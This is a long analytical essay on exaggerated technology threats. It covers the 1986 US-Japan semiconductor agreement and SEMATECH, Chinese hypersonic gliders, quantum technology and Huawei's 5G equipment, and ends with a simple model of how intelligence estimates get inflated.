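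In 1985 American chip companies complained to their government that Japan was closed to foreign chips and that its firms were "dumping" chips, or selling them abroad at unfairly low prices. Facing heavy duties, Japan agreed to a settlement on 30 July 1986. The Commerce Department would set a minimum price for each Japanese company's memory chips in the United States, and Japan would monitor its firms' prices elsewhere. In a secret letter, Japan acknowledged the American industry's expectation that foreign firms' share of the Japanese market would rise from 8.5 per cent to slightly more than 20 per cent within five years.

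The United States soon accused Japan of breaking the agreement. According to Irwin, the CIA lured salesmen for the Japanese company Oki into selling chips in Hong Kong below the minimum price, and American negotiators showed the invoices to Japanese officials. On 17 April 1987 Reagan imposed tariffs of 100 per cent on $300 million worth of Japanese computers, televisions and power tools.

Japan's trade ministry could raise prices only by pressing companies to make fewer chips. The price of a 256K chip rose from about $2.20 at the end of 1986 to $3.50 two years later, mainly because demand had surged, though the production cuts contributed. Japanese companies earned an estimated $1.2 billion in 1988 from the newest memory chips. Texas Instruments and Micron also did well, but no American company that had left the business returned. Several American companies planned a joint DRAM factory, U.S.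 Memories, but the plan collapsed in January 1990 because too few buyers would commit themselves.

Baldwin (1994), in *The impact of the 1986 US-Japan semiconductor agreement*, concluded that the minimum price hurt American industry more than Japanese industry. The minimum did not apply inside Japan, so Japanese computer makers paid less for memory than their foreign rivals. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, went further in *Let the U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Agreement Expire*, claiming that the agreement had "nearly destroyed America's computer industry". This was an exaggeration too, since the shortage of one component hurt computer makers but did not threaten most of them. In 1991 the two governments dropped the minimum prices but kept the 20 per cent target, which foreign firms reached in late 1992.

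### Did SEMATECH rescue American chipmakers?

Fourteen American companies founded SEMATECH in 1987 to improve manufacturing methods together, much as the Defense Science Board had proposed. From 1988 the Pentagon gave it $100 million a year, and its members contributed a similar amount. Federal support ended in 1996, having totaled more than $800 million.

SEMATECH came to concentrate on American makers of chip-making equipment. Their share of the world market had fallen from over 90 per cent in the early 1970s to less than half by 1986. They regained the lead in the early 1990s, and in 1993 SEMATECH showed that it could make advanced chips using only American equipment. Its members kept funding it after the subsidy ended, which suggests that they found it useful.

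Even if SEMATECH worked, it may not have needed public money. Irwin and the economist Peter Klenow estimated in a separate study that its members spent about $300 million a year less on research than they otherwise would have. The companies seem to have used the consortium to avoid duplicating one another's work, and those savings could have justified its cost without a subsidy. SEMATECH also failed to save GCA, an American maker of the machines that print circuits onto silicon, which closed in 1993. Japanese companies, and later a Dutch one, dominated the market for that equipment.

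American chip companies as a whole regained the world lead in 1993. SEMATECH may have contributed to this, but the biggest gains came from Intel, whose microprocessors sold because software for personal computers required them. Better machinery helped Intel make more of them but did not create that advantage.

### Why Japan's lead stopped growing

Japan's share of open-market chip sales rose by more than two percentage points a year between 1975 and 1986. Forecasters assumed that the rise would continue for another decade, although much of it came from memory chips, where Japanese firms had little left to gain. DRAMs, a type of memory chip, made up only 7 per cent of American chip purchases in 1985. Part of the 1986 jump in Japan's share came from the yen's sharp rise against the dollar, which increased the dollar value of chips sold in Japan.

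The weakest step in the board's reasoning was its claim that other chips were "very likely to follow DRAMs" abroad. The board itself still judged the United States to be ahead in microprocessors and software, though it thought the lead in microprocessors was shrinking. Intel gave up memory chips in 1985, and sales of processors, which rivals could not easily copy, made it the world's largest chip company by 1992. From 1987 the Taiwanese company TSMC made chips that other firms designed, so a company no longer needed its own factory to lead in design.

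Korean companies then took the lead in DRAMs from Japan, as Japan had taken it from the United States. The higher prices that followed the 1986 agreement helped Samsung and others enter the business, and by the early 1990s Samsung was the largest maker of DRAMs. It kept investing during slumps, as Japanese firms had done a decade earlier.

Japanese firms were by then less able to respond. Irwin suggests that close ties to banks had been perhaps their most decisive advantage, because the banks financed them through bad years. Share prices in Tokyo fell by more than 60 per cent between the end of 1989 and August 1992, land prices followed, and bad loans crippled the banks. Japan's share of the world chip market had already peaked at about half in 1988, so the crash cannot have started the decline, but it made recovery harder. Elpida, which combined the DRAM businesses of several Japanese companies,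 went bankrupt in 2012, and Micron bought it the following year.

The board continued to worry about foreign supply after the Japanese challenge faded. It published *High Performance Microchip Supply* in 2005, and during the coronavirus pandemic another of its task forces was working on *Ensuring Microelectronics Superiority*. By then factories in Taiwan made most of the world's most advanced chips, many of them for American companies. The board had been right in 1987 that manufacturing might move abroad, but it wrongly expected manufacturing to go to Japan and design to follow.

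### Can a successful warning look like a false alarm?

Anyone who gave these warnings could reply that the United States avoided the danger because it listened. William Norris, who led the creation of the MCC research consortium, warned that the United States would "suffer irreparable losses in both domestic and international markets" if it did not respond successfully (quoted in Clifford's *Dreaming Up the Future Computer*). Later American success could not prove him wrong, because he had predicted only what would happen if the response failed. Paul Nitze had similarly defended the forecast of Soviet missile defences by arguing that Moscow had given them up because of American warheads.

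American action on the warnings cannot explain why the missile gap never appeared. Soviet leaders had decided by 1958 to wait for a better missile, before Kennedy or anyone else had acted on the forecast for 1961. That explanation is more plausible in the Japanese case, because the American government and companies did act, and the American recovery followed.

One way to test whether protection caused the recovery is to compare the products that received it with those that did not. Memory chips received the most direct protection, yet the American firms that had left the market did not return. Microprocessors had no minimum price, and they led the recovery. Micron is the best evidence that protection helped. It was struggling when the agreement came, its sales grew sixfold between 1986 and 1988, and it may owe its survival to the higher prices.

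Timing is another test of whether the response caused the recovery. Neither the agreement nor SEMATECH can have caused Intel to leave memory chips, because it left a year before the agreement and two years before SEMATECH existed. American equipment makers recovered after SEMATECH began to help them, so the argument that the response worked is stronger for them, although a full test would compare the firms SEMATECH supported with similar firms it did not.

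Companies also received warnings from outside the government. Hewlett-Packard's figures on defects embarrassed American manufacturers, who at first denied them and then considerably improved their memory chips. The figures measured a problem that managers could fix, and they probably did more good than forecasts of national decline.

High-definition television is the clearest test of the threat because the government refused to fund the proposed remedy. The electronics industry had asked for $1.35 billion to prevent Japan from using the technology to take over chips and computers, but the takeover did not happen even without the money.

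## Were the alarms over Chinese hypersonic weapons, quantum technology and 5G justified?

At worst, American officials had feared depending on Japan, an ally, for chips. By the late 2010s they were worried about China, a country they might one day have to fight, and warned that it was ahead in hypersonic missiles, quantum technology and 5G, the fifth generation of mobile phone networks.

Unlike the Soviet Union in 1960, China already had much of what the warnings described. The table checks each technology against the four claims that make up a gap. Quantum technology has a row for each of its three fields because China's position differs among them.

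| Technology | Possession | Quantity | Lead | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypersonic glide missiles | true | true for medium range | true in deployment | overstated for attacks on the United States, partly true in the western Pacific |
| Quantum communication | true | true | true | small so far |
| Quantum computing | experimental machines only | false | false | would be grave, but no country can do it yet |
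| Quantum sensing | true | unclear | roughly level | unproven |
| 5G equipment | true | true | true in sales | spying possible but unproven, economic dominance did not follow |

### How a boost-glide missile flies

"Hypersonic" means faster than Mach 5, which is five times the speed of sound or about a mile a second. Warheads from long-range ballistic missiles have flown faster than that since the 1950s, so speed does not distinguish the new weapons. A ballistic missile's rocket burns for a few minutes, then the warhead coasts through space and falls in an arc. Radar operators who track part of the arc can work out where the warhead will land. On the most efficient path to a target 8,000 kilometres away, the warhead climbs more than 1,000 kilometres.

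A boost-glide missile starts on the same kind of rocket, which releases an unpowered glider. The glider enters the atmosphere early, pulls up, and flies nearly level for up to several thousand kilometres, mostly between 25 and 50 kilometres above the ground, before diving at its target. The air holds it up and lets it turn, so defenders cannot tell from its early path where it is going.

Advocates of these weapons and many journalists claimed much more for them. Tracy and Wright's *Modeling the Performance of Hypersonic Boost-Glide Missiles* (2021) quotes descriptions of "unmatched speed" and of missiles "nearly invisible" to existing warning systems. In January 2020 Thomas Modly, the acting secretary of the Navy, said that hypersonic weapons could "pose an existential threat to our nation", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).

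### The test of July 2021

On 27 July 2021 China launched a glider on a rocket that carried it round the world. The Pentagon later put the flight at about 40,000 kilometres and more than 100 minutes, according to The War Zone's *More Details On China's Exotic Orbital Hypersonic Weapon Come To Light*. The *Financial Times* first reported the test on 16 October, claiming that it had caught American intelligence by surprise and that China was "far more advanced than US officials realised", according to Cyprus Mail's *China surprises U.S. with hypersonic missile test, FT reports* (2021).

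The glider missed its target by up to two dozen miles (Bugos, *China Tested Hypersonic Capability, U.S. Says*, 2021). A second test followed on 13 August, and China's foreign ministry called the July launch a routine trial of a reusable spacecraft (CSIS, *China Tests Orbital Hypersonic Weapon*). By January 2022 there were also reports that the glider had released a projectile in flight (Arms Control Today, *Chinese Hypersonic Glider Said to Fire Projectile*, 2022).

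General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave the alarm its slogan when he compared China's hypersonic test to Sputnik. He was not sure that it was quite a Sputnik moment but thought it "very close to that", as Axios' *Top general* (2021) reported on 27 October. A week later he drew back, explaining that Sputnik had been totally new, whereas the United States had been developing hypersonic missiles for years (Bertuca, 2021, *Milley says China's 'very significant' hypersonic test creates 'strategic instability'*). *How China projects Hypersonic Capabilities into Space* (Lau, 2023) reports that his deputy, General John Hyten, believed China might one day be able to launch a surprise nuclear attack.

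A missile that goes partly into orbit could surprise the United States by approaching over the South Pole, avoiding warning radars that face north. But the southern route from Beijing to Washington is about 29,000 kilometres, compared with 11,000 by the shortest path. At the average speed of the July test, the flight would take more than an hour, while a ballistic missile over the Arctic takes about half an hour. American infrared satellites would also see the launch, though analysts might mistake it for a space launch. The Soviet Union kept missiles with a similar orbital path, but without gliders, on duty from 1969 to 1983.

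The system would not pose a new kind of threat to American cities either, since Chinese ballistic missiles could already reach them. RUSI's *China's New Hypersonic Capability* takes the system's poor accuracy as a sign that it is meant mainly for striking cities, which would suit retaliation better than an attack on American missile silos. The 2021 version may have been too inaccurate even for that, because a nuclear warhead that landed two dozen miles off target would leave most cities standing.

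### Speed, heat and visibility

Tracy and Wright tested the claims about speed and invisibility with a computer model of a glider. They based it on the HTV-2, an American experimental vehicle that flew in 2010 and 2011. A glider's most important property is its lift-to-drag ratio (L/D), which was about 2.6 for the HTV-2.

A glider flying level needs enough lift to support its weight, less the part that its speed around the curved Earth offsets. The rate at which drag slows it is therefore roughly

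(g − v²/r) ÷ (L/D)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.8 metres per second squared), v is the speed and r is the distance from the centre of the Earth. At 6 kilometres a second, a typical speed for the start of an intercontinental glide, the HTV-2 would lose about 1.6 metres a second every second. At 3 kilometres a second it would lose 3.2, so the drag doubles as the glider slows. In Tracy and Wright's full simulation, the glider lost half its speed in 6,000 kilometres.

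A ballistic warhead on the same rocket avoids almost all of this drag because it spends most of its flight above the atmosphere. On its usual high arc, it travels farther than the glider and arrives slightly later. But the rocket can also launch the warhead on a flatter arc, called a depressed trajectory. The warhead then arrives before the glider, and its lead grows with distance.

Drag also heats the glider. At 5.4 kilometres a second, the model gives temperatures of 1,310 to 1,950 kelvin along most of its upper surface, while a warhead coasting through space is usually below 300 kelvin. Anything that hot radiates strongly in the infrared, which American warning satellites have monitored since the 1970s to detect rocket launches. The older satellites can detect sources as faint as about 20 kilowatts per steradian (the unit of solid angle). A glider that began at 6 kilometres a second would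 stay above that threshold for 19 minutes, covering about three-quarters of its maximum range.

Newer satellites could probably track a hypersonic glider almost to the end of its flight. By the time it became too dim for them to see, it could turn aside by no more than about 200 kilometres, so it would have to land within an area the size of Pennsylvania. The curve of the Earth hides a low glider from ground radar until it is within a few hundred kilometres, so a country without warning satellites would have little notice.

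Breaking Defense (2021) questioned whether the study's 2011 vehicle, the HTV-2, could represent today's weapons. Tracy and Wright had already acknowledged that a better glider would change their results; in their formula, doubling the lift-to-drag ratio (L/D) halves the drag. *Hypersonic Weapons* (Wright and Tracy, 2023) estimates that the current American glider has an L/D of 2.2, which probably makes it worse than the HTV-2. The glider on China's DF-17 missile appears to have a flatter, wedge-like shape that should give more lift, but China has not published its performance.

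Tracy worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists, which opposes a hypersonic arms race, but the Congressional Research Service supports the central finding, writing that a glider would not travel faster than a ballistic warhead.

### The advantage that is real

Gliders are good at getting past some defences. Wright and Tracy point out that the American interceptors built to stop long-range missiles work only above about 100 kilometres. THAAD, a regional defence system, works only above about 40 kilometres. Gliders slower than about Mach 10 fly below that height, so neither system can hit them while they glide.

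Short-range interceptors such as Patriot can operate at those heights, but each protects only a small area. To evade them, a glider has to stay well above Mach 5 all the way to its target, and it loses speed with every turn.

This matters most in the western Pacific, where American bases and ships rely on missile defences. Even there, a cheaper ballistic missile with a warhead that steers only in the last part of its fall can do much of what a glider does. The Congressional Budget Office, which Wright and Tracy cite, estimated in 2023 that gliders could cost a third more than such missiles of the same range.

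Most of this was public before the Chinese test. *Hypersonic Boost-Glide Weapons* (Acton 2015) used Pentagon data on the HTV-2 to calculate how much warning a country would have of a glider attack. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Slowing the Hypersonic Arms Race*, published in April 2021, three months before the launch, argued that existing satellites could detect gliders and that ballistic missiles would arrive sooner. Officials who spoke of unmatched speed a year or two earlier could have checked that claim. Outsiders could not have known that China was about to fly a glider round the world, so that part of the surprise was genuine.

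### What each side has fielded

China declared the DF-17 operational in October 2019. Estimates of its range run from about 1,200 to 2,400 kilometres. The highest, from The Straits Times' *China develops missile to target planes thousands of kilometres away*, would leave Guam, the main American base in the region, just out of range. The same article reports that another missile, the DF-27, can reach Hawaii, and that China has gliders that launch missiles at aircraft, though its only source for the gliders is one unnamed person. Chinese television first showed a DF-17 launch in June 2026, according to Global Times' *Chinese official media showcases DF-17 hypersonic missile launch for first time* (2026).

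The American equivalent is the Army's Dark Eagle, which has a reported range of 1,725 miles (about 2,800 kilometres). The Army planned to have its first battery ready in fiscal year 2023. In an October 2021 test, five days after the *Financial Times* story, the booster failed before the glider could separate. Another test failed in June 2022. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Army's Long-Range Hypersonic Weapon (LRHW)* (2026), the first fully successful flight was announced in June 2024.

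A Dark Eagle unit held its activation ceremony in December 2025 (Sweitzer, 2025, *Long-Range Hypersonic Weapon System Battery activates on Joint Base Lewis-McChord*, written for the Army). Three months later an official was still promising that the missiles would arrive soon. On 19 November 2026 Lieutenant General Frank Lozano, who runs the programme, said in an interview that the first battery was fully fielded, but he would not say when or where it had been fielded. UA.News' *US Army declares first hypersonic battery ready* notes that Bloomberg had reported the opposite a month earlier, and that Lozano did not directly dispute the report.

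A Dark Eagle battery has four launchers and up to eight missiles. Government auditors quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Army Declares Dark Eagle Hypersonic Battery "Ready To Go"* (2026) said the factory can make at most six or seven missiles a year, so a full load takes more than a year to produce. In March, Bloomberg's *Pentagon Test Office Needs More Data On New Hypersonic Missile* (2026) reported that the Pentagon's testing office did not expect to have enough data to judge the weapon's effectiveness until early 2027.

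China therefore led by about seven years in putting a glide missile into service. This slightly overstates its advantage, because American gliders carry conventional explosives and have to land much closer to the target than nuclear ones would. Still, a war planner in 2026 could count on Chinese glide missiles but hardly on American ones. The error in the alarm was about what the weapons could do to the United States itself.

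### Three quantum technologies

Quantum technologies control the states of single particles, such as photons. Quantum communication uses these states to protect messages, quantum computing to solve certain problems much faster than ordinary computers, and quantum sensing to measure gravity, magnetic fields or time very precisely. China's 2021 five-year plan lists the three separately, according to CSIS's *Understanding China's Quest for Quantum Advancement*. Warnings about China often failed to distinguish them, although only quantum computing threatens secrets.

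China's lead in quantum communication began with Micius, launched in August 2016. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, calls it the world's first quantum satellite. The main technique is quantum key distribution, in which two people exchange photons to agree on a secret key and then use it to encrypt an ordinary message. An eavesdropper has to measure the photons, which disturbs them, so the two can detect the intrusion and discard the key.

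Optical fibre absorbs photons, so almost none arrive after a few hundred kilometres, while a satellite sends them mostly through empty space. In 2017 the Chinese satellite Micius sent one photon of each entangled pair to each of two stations 1,200 kilometres apart, and supplied the keys for an encrypted video call between Beijing and Vienna. That year China also opened a fibre link of about 2,000 kilometres between Beijing and Shanghai, with 32 stations to relay the keys.

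No other country had a comparable quantum network, but the lead gives China little power over other countries. At best, the network makes Chinese messages harder to read. It is also less secure than the physics suggests, because an attacker could steal the copies of the keys held at the relay stations or, in the Vienna call, on the satellite itself. In 2019 the Defense Science Board, the panel that had warned about Japanese chips, judged that quantum key distribution was not good enough for military use. The National Security Agency advises against using it to protect secret systems. American agencies prefer new encryption methods that run on ordinary computers and should not be breakable by a quantum computer. The government published standards for the first of these methods in August 2024.

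The most dramatic claim about quantum sensing was a Chinese company's 2016 announcement of a "quantum radar" that could find stealth aircraft. A 2019 Defense Science Board study concluded that quantum radar would give American forces no improvement. The board was more hopeful about quantum sensors for navigation when satellite signals fail.

### The fifteen billion dollars

Congress responded to foreign quantum programmes, including China's, with the National Quantum Initiative Act, which President Trump signed on 21 December 2018. The act authorised about $1.2 billion for research over five years. Inside Quantum Technology's *China Outspending the US in Quantum Technology 10 Times Over* (2019) compared this with the $10 billion that China was "allegedly" spending on a single national laboratory, and noted in brackets that the number was disputed. The warning came partly from John Prisco,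 whose company, Quantum Xchange, sold protection against quantum attacks.

The larger total that replaced it came from the consulting firm McKinsey, whose *Betting big on quantum* says that China had committed $15.3 billion in public funds, eight times the American $1.9 billion. Think tanks and a congressional commission repeated the Chinese figure. *The $15.3 Billion Number That Everyone Cites and Nobody Can Verify*, a specialist article on quantum.security, says that the figure represents announced government investments, that McKinsey has never explained in detail how it got there, and that a senior Chinese quantum physicist thinks it is three to four times too high. The article argues that the true amount is unknowable.

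If the physicist is right, China had committed between about $3.8 billion and $5.1 billion. Breaking Defense's *China's investing billions in quantum R&D* (2024) cites another estimate of $4 billion and puts the American commitment by then at $3.7 billion. On those numbers, the two governments were nearly level. The Wire China's *The Quantum Panic* (2025) says the reported $10 billion for the laboratory had probably inflated the larger totals. The comparison leaves out private investment, which is much larger in the United States.

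One of the first articles to use the $10 billion figure had said it was doubtful, so anyone who checked could have known. China's supposed advantage fell from eight times to about four because the American figure kept changing while the Chinese one stayed the same.

### The claim to have broken RSA

A quantum computer could one day decrypt much of the world's encrypted traffic. RSA, one of the main methods of encryption, relies on the difficulty of finding two prime numbers from their product alone. In 1994 the American mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could find them quickly. Building one is hard because quantum bits, or qubits, are prone to errors, and correcting the errors takes many more qubits. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that breaking a standard 2,048-bit RSA key would take 20 million qubits. Gidney lowered the estimate to under a million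 in 2025.

In December 2022 two dozen Chinese researchers posted a paper that put the number of qubits needed to break RSA at 372. IBM had announced a 433-qubit chip the month before, so it seemed that a machine able to break RSA might already exist. The team adapted an older method than Shor's, by the German mathematician Claus Schnorr, which turns factoring into a long series of searches and needs no quantum computer. They used ten qubits to improve the searches and factored a 48-bit number, which a home computer can do in well under a second. That number has 15 decimal digits, while a 2,048-bit RSA key has 617.

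The paper conceded that any gain in speed was unclear. Scott Aaronson, an American quantum computing researcher, made that his main objection in early January 2023, within two weeks of the paper's release. He doubted that the method would beat Schnorr's on a laptop. Later that year, Tanuj Khattar and Noureldin Yosry of Google wrote a program to test the claim. The method worked for numbers up to 70 bits but failed at 80 because it no longer found enough of the mathematical relations it needed. More or better qubits would not have helped, because the test already assumed a perfect quantum computer for the search step.

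In October 2024, newspapers similarly reported that researchers at Shanghai University had cracked military-grade encryption. The researchers had factored a seven-digit (22-bit) number on a machine made by D-Wave, a company founded in Canada.

### Who is ahead in quantum technology?

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, compared American and Chinese quantum technology in 2024 and found China ahead in communication, level in sensing and behind in computing, according to The Quantum Insider's *No, China Isn't a Decade Ahead of The U.S. in Quantum Computing* (2024). The Quantum Insider doubts that such a lead can be measured in years. Other measures favour China more. It has twice as many quantum patents as the United States, and an Australian institute found that it led influential research in three of four areas. However, patents vary greatly in value,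 and research papers do not show which country can build a quantum computer.

In December 2024 Google reported a chip that made fewer errors as it used more qubits for error correction, a requirement for any useful quantum computer. A Chinese team reported the same result about a year later, with a smaller reduction in errors. The lag was short, but both results are a long way from breaking RSA encryption. Edward Parker, a physical scientist at RAND, told The Wire China that there was a decent chance the technology would be as transformative as the internet and a decent chance that it would fizzle out.

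*China's State-Backed Quantum Ecosystem*, which summarises work by an American policy group, reports that Chinese quantum companies depend on government customers and subsidies to survive until a real market exists. The group does not expect them to displace American firms soon. The more urgent danger is that a rival may be storing encrypted traffic now to read once a quantum computer can decrypt it. The new encryption standards protect any message sent after the switch to them, whichever country builds that computer.

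### Huawei's lead in 5G

The third alarm concerned 5G network equipment, which was already on sale. The main parts of a mobile network are the base stations, which exchange radio signals with phones, and the core network, which routes traffic and keeps subscribers' records. By 2020 the Chinese company Huawei was selling about 30 per cent of the world's telecommunications equipment, roughly as much as its nearest competitors, Nokia of Finland and Ericsson of Sweden, combined. No American company still made a full range of base stations. The company that inherited AT&T's equipment business had merged with a French company in 2006, and Nokia had later bought the merged company.

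In February 2020 the American attorney general, William Barr, said that China had captured 40 per cent of the market for 5G infrastructure and that, for the first time in history, the United States was not leading the next era of technology. He cited an estimate that industry running on 5G could create $23 trillion of economic opportunities by 2025, and suggested that the United States might take a controlling stake in Nokia or Ericsson.

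Huawei did lead in sales, as Japan had in memory chips, but it did not lead in everything. American and South Korean companies started the first mobile 5G services in April 2019, seven months before China, and Huawei's equipment relied on chips made with American technology. China then built its network much faster and had more than four million 5G base stations by the end of 2024.

The United States built its own 5G networks without Huawei. In April 2019 the Defense Innovation Board, another panel advising the Pentagon, described a domestic cause of the country's slow start. American companies were using very high radio frequencies, which carry only a short distance, partly because the armed forces occupied the better ones. The board wanted the Pentagon to share them. The economic gains were also much smaller than Barr's figure. By 2025 most people used 5G as a faster connection for their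 phones.

### Could Huawei spy?

A company's market share does not show whether it spies or how useful it could be to spies. The case against Huawei rested mainly on what it could do. Its engineers maintain the networks it sells, and a Chinese law of 2017 obliges organisations to support state intelligence work. In the terms used for the missile estimates, this was an estimate of capability, but American officials often spoke as if it were a finding. In February 2020 they told the *Wall Street Journal* that Huawei could secretly use the access points that networks provide for police wiretaps. Huawei denied it, and the officials published no evidence.

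Britain was in the best position to check Huawei's equipment. In 2010 Huawei agreed to fund a centre near Oxford where engineers with British security clearance examined it. A board led by the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre oversaw the work and reported each year. In its March 2019 report, the board strongly criticised the equipment's quality. The engineers could not confirm that the software running in British networks matched the code Huawei had given them to inspect. In one product they found 70 complete copies of a common security library, in four different versions, some old enough to have well-known flaws. The board could offer only limited assurance that the risk was manageable.

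It also said that the cyber security centre did not believe Chinese state interference had caused the defects. Careless software is still dangerous, because hackers from any country can exploit its flaws. But the finding, which came from the people who had examined the equipment most closely, weakened the claim that Huawei had built in deliberate back doors.

### The bans

Australia barred Huawei from its 5G networks in August 2018. Its security officials argued that the core and the base stations would no longer be separate enough in 5G for a government to ban a risky supplier from the core but allow it in the base stations. Britain disagreed at first, and in January 2020 it banned Huawei from the core but allowed it to supply up to 35 per cent of the rest.

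Six months later Britain reversed this and ordered companies to remove Huawei from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. It cited an American decision in May to cut Huawei off from chips made with American tools, which would have left British engineers to assess equipment built from unfamiliar replacement parts. Ministers expected the reversal to delay 5G by two or three years and cost up to £2 billion. The government did not publicly cite new evidence of spying, but political pressure from Washington and from its own members of Parliament probably contributed to the decision.

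In the United States the large carriers had avoided Huawei for years, but small rural companies had bought its equipment because it was cheap. In 2020 Congress ordered the removal of equipment made by Huawei and ZTE, a smaller Chinese supplier, and provided $1.9 billion to pay for replacements. After receiving 126 applications, the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates the industry, found that the work would cost $4.98 billion. For several years it could pay companies only about 40 per cent of their approved costs, and some said they might have to shut down service. Congress supplied the remaining $3.08 billion in December 2024.

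By then Americans had learned that Chinese hackers were inside their largest networks. The group, which Microsoft named Salt Typhoon, had entered at least nine telecommunications companies, according to the White House, and press reports named AT&T and Verizon among them. It stole customers' call records and the private communications of a small number of people in politics and government. It also reached the companies' systems for court-ordered wiretaps, much the same access that officials had said Huawei might exploit. The hackers did not need Huawei's help, because they got in with stolen passwords and through known flaws in network equipment, including routers made by the American company Cisco.

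Supporters of the bans can fairly reply that the attack showed China's intelligence services wanted to be inside American phone networks. A cooperative supplier would have given them easier access, and perhaps the means to shut the networks down in a war. Removing Huawei equipment cost $5 billion and closed one possible route into the networks, but others stayed open because companies had not installed updates or protected their passwords.

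In January 2025 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that carriers had a legal duty to secure their networks against such intrusions. In November, under a new chairman, it withdrew the ruling, saying that the companies had agreed to improve their defences voluntarily.

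## How do intelligence agencies, industry and politicians produce an exaggerated threat?

In 1960, forecasts of how many missiles the Soviet Union would soon have went through several people before reaching American newspaper readers. An analyst worked out a number from fragmentary evidence, a committee agreed on a range, an Air Force officer leaked his own higher figure, and a columnist chose to print it. Each of them could raise the figure without lying, and the increases compounded.

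Scholars disagree about which cause of threat inflation matters most. The volume edited by Thrall and Cramer sets out four explanations: the uncertainty of international politics (realism), domestic politics, errors of judgement (psychology), and shared ideas about what is dangerous (constructivism).

### Guessing what a secretive rival will do

When a government hides its weapons, foreign analysts use assumptions to narrow a wide range of possibilities. The easiest is mirror-imaging, or judging the rival by one's own country. According to The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (2022), the historian Lawrence Freedman found that estimators often used "the American analogue" to settle ambiguous points about Soviet missiles. They used American industry's capacity to estimate how many missiles Soviet factories could make each year. Freedman found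 that neither the evidence nor past experience justified the result.

American planners worried most about a "nuclear Pearl Harbor", while Soviet leaders feared that a rearmed Germany would invade overland again, as it had in 1941, but with nuclear artillery. From 1945 until the early 1960s the Soviet Union spent more on air defences than on its strategic offensive forces. Until about 1960 the Soviet army controlled the country's long-range missiles and had no interest in attacking another continent.

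Mirror-imaging, the assumption that an adversary will act as one's own country would, is better at predicting which weapons will be misjudged than whether analysts will expect too many or too few. It helps explain why American analysts expected too many Soviet heavy bombers and too few medium ones. It cannot explain the size of the missile forecast, because the agencies expected far more Soviet ICBMs than the United States planned to build.

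British analysts had much the same raw intelligence as the Americans but estimated the Soviet ICBM programme more accurately, so that intelligence did not make the American figures inevitable. British estimates of medium-range missiles were poor for most of the period.

### Why a cautious analyst aims high

American analysts feared underestimating a threat more than overestimating it. NDU Press (2016), the publisher of the US National Defense University, similarly describes security planning as "heavily weighted" towards detecting threats as early as possible.

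Suppose an analyst must give a single figure, q, for the number of launchers a rival has. If the true number is higher, each launcher he missed costs c_u. If it is lower, each imaginary launcher costs c_o. Raising q by one launcher saves c_u if the true number is above q and costs c_o if it is below. He should keep raising q until the expected saving equals the expected cost:

c_u × P(true number above q) = c_o × P(true number below q)

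The two probabilities add up to one, so

P(true number below q) = c_u ÷ (c_u + c_o)

This value of q is the c_u/(c_u + c_o) quantile of the analyst's beliefs. If both kinds of error are equally bad, it is the median, the figure he thinks is equally likely to be too high or too low. If underestimating is nine times as bad as overestimating, he should choose the figure he thinks has a 90 per cent chance of being too high.

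In an invented example, an analyst's median estimate is 50 launchers, and his uncertainty follows a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the number follows a bell curve. He therefore thinks the true number is as likely to be above 100 as below 25. The width of the curve, sigma, is 1, so he sees about a two-thirds chance that the number lies between 18 and 136. If an underestimate is nine times as bad as an overestimate of the same size, his best single figure is 50 × e^1.28, or about 180.

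The analyst passes on an estimate of 180 launchers without explaining how he chose it. A military planner takes it as the median, assumes the same uncertainty and the same costs, and prepares for about 650. The analyst would have put the chance of that many launchers at about 1 in 200. Each man was reasonably cautious, but together they counted the same risk twice.

The table shows how the result depends on the costs and on the quality of the evidence. An analyst with good photographs might have a sigma of 0.25.

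| Cost of underestimating against overestimating | Figure with poor evidence (sigma 1) | Figure with good evidence (sigma 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 3 to 1 | 98 | 59 |
| 9 to 1 | 180 | 69 |
| 9 to 1, applied twice | 650 | 95 |

Better evidence reduces the exaggeration even if everyone remains just as cautious, which helps explain why satellite photographs lowered the missile estimates when years of argument had not. The calculation also suggests that the analyst should report his whole range of beliefs, so that only the planner adjusts for the greater danger of underestimating the threat.

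Garthoff writes that estimators almost never considered that Soviet programmes might partly be reactions to American ones. If overestimating a rival leads a country to build more weapons, and the rival responds, overestimating does more harm than the analysts supposed.

The model also predicts that a cautious analyst will guess too high nine times in ten, but American forecasts in the 1960s were mostly too low. Wohlstetter, who attacked the "myth of invariable U.S. overestimation", thought that embarrassment over the missile gap had contributed to the low forecasts. That fits the model if guessing too high had become more harmful to the forecasters themselves, whether or not it had become more harmful to the country.

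### Picking the highest figure

Now suppose that the rival really has 50 launchers and that three agencies make independent best guesses without hedging. Their guesses scatter around 50 with the same lognormal spread as before, and a newspaper prints only the highest. The chance that all three guesses fall below a given number is the cube of the chance that one does, so the median of the highest guess is the number that each agency has a 79 per cent chance of staying below, about 113. If each agency had first hedged by treating an underestimate as nine times as bad as an overestimate, the highest figure would typically be about 410.

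Real agencies share evidence and assumptions, so they tend to err in the same direction, which makes the effect smaller. But people who want to raise an alarm often have more than three figures to choose from, and the highest of ten independent guesses would typically be about 220, even without hedging. Readers who know only the published figure cannot tell how many lower ones somebody passed over.

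Officials can select evidence in the same way within a single document. *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas* (Kaufmann, 2004) describes how the Bush administration released part of a secret estimate of Iraqi weapons shortly before Congress voted on war in October 2002, but withheld forty caveats and dissents. In one dissent, the State Department's intelligence bureau concluded that the aluminium tubes Iraq was trying to buy were not for nuclear use. The administration did not declassify the dissents until July 2003, after the invasion.

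### Services, contractors and experts

During the bomber gap, Congress gave the Air Force about $900 million more than Eisenhower had requested, or a little over five dollars per American. Few people would study Soviet aircraft production to save five dollars, but the Air Force and its suppliers had good reason to argue for the spending. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that favours a more restrained foreign policy, explains American threat inflation by this imbalance between concentrated benefits and widely spread costs.

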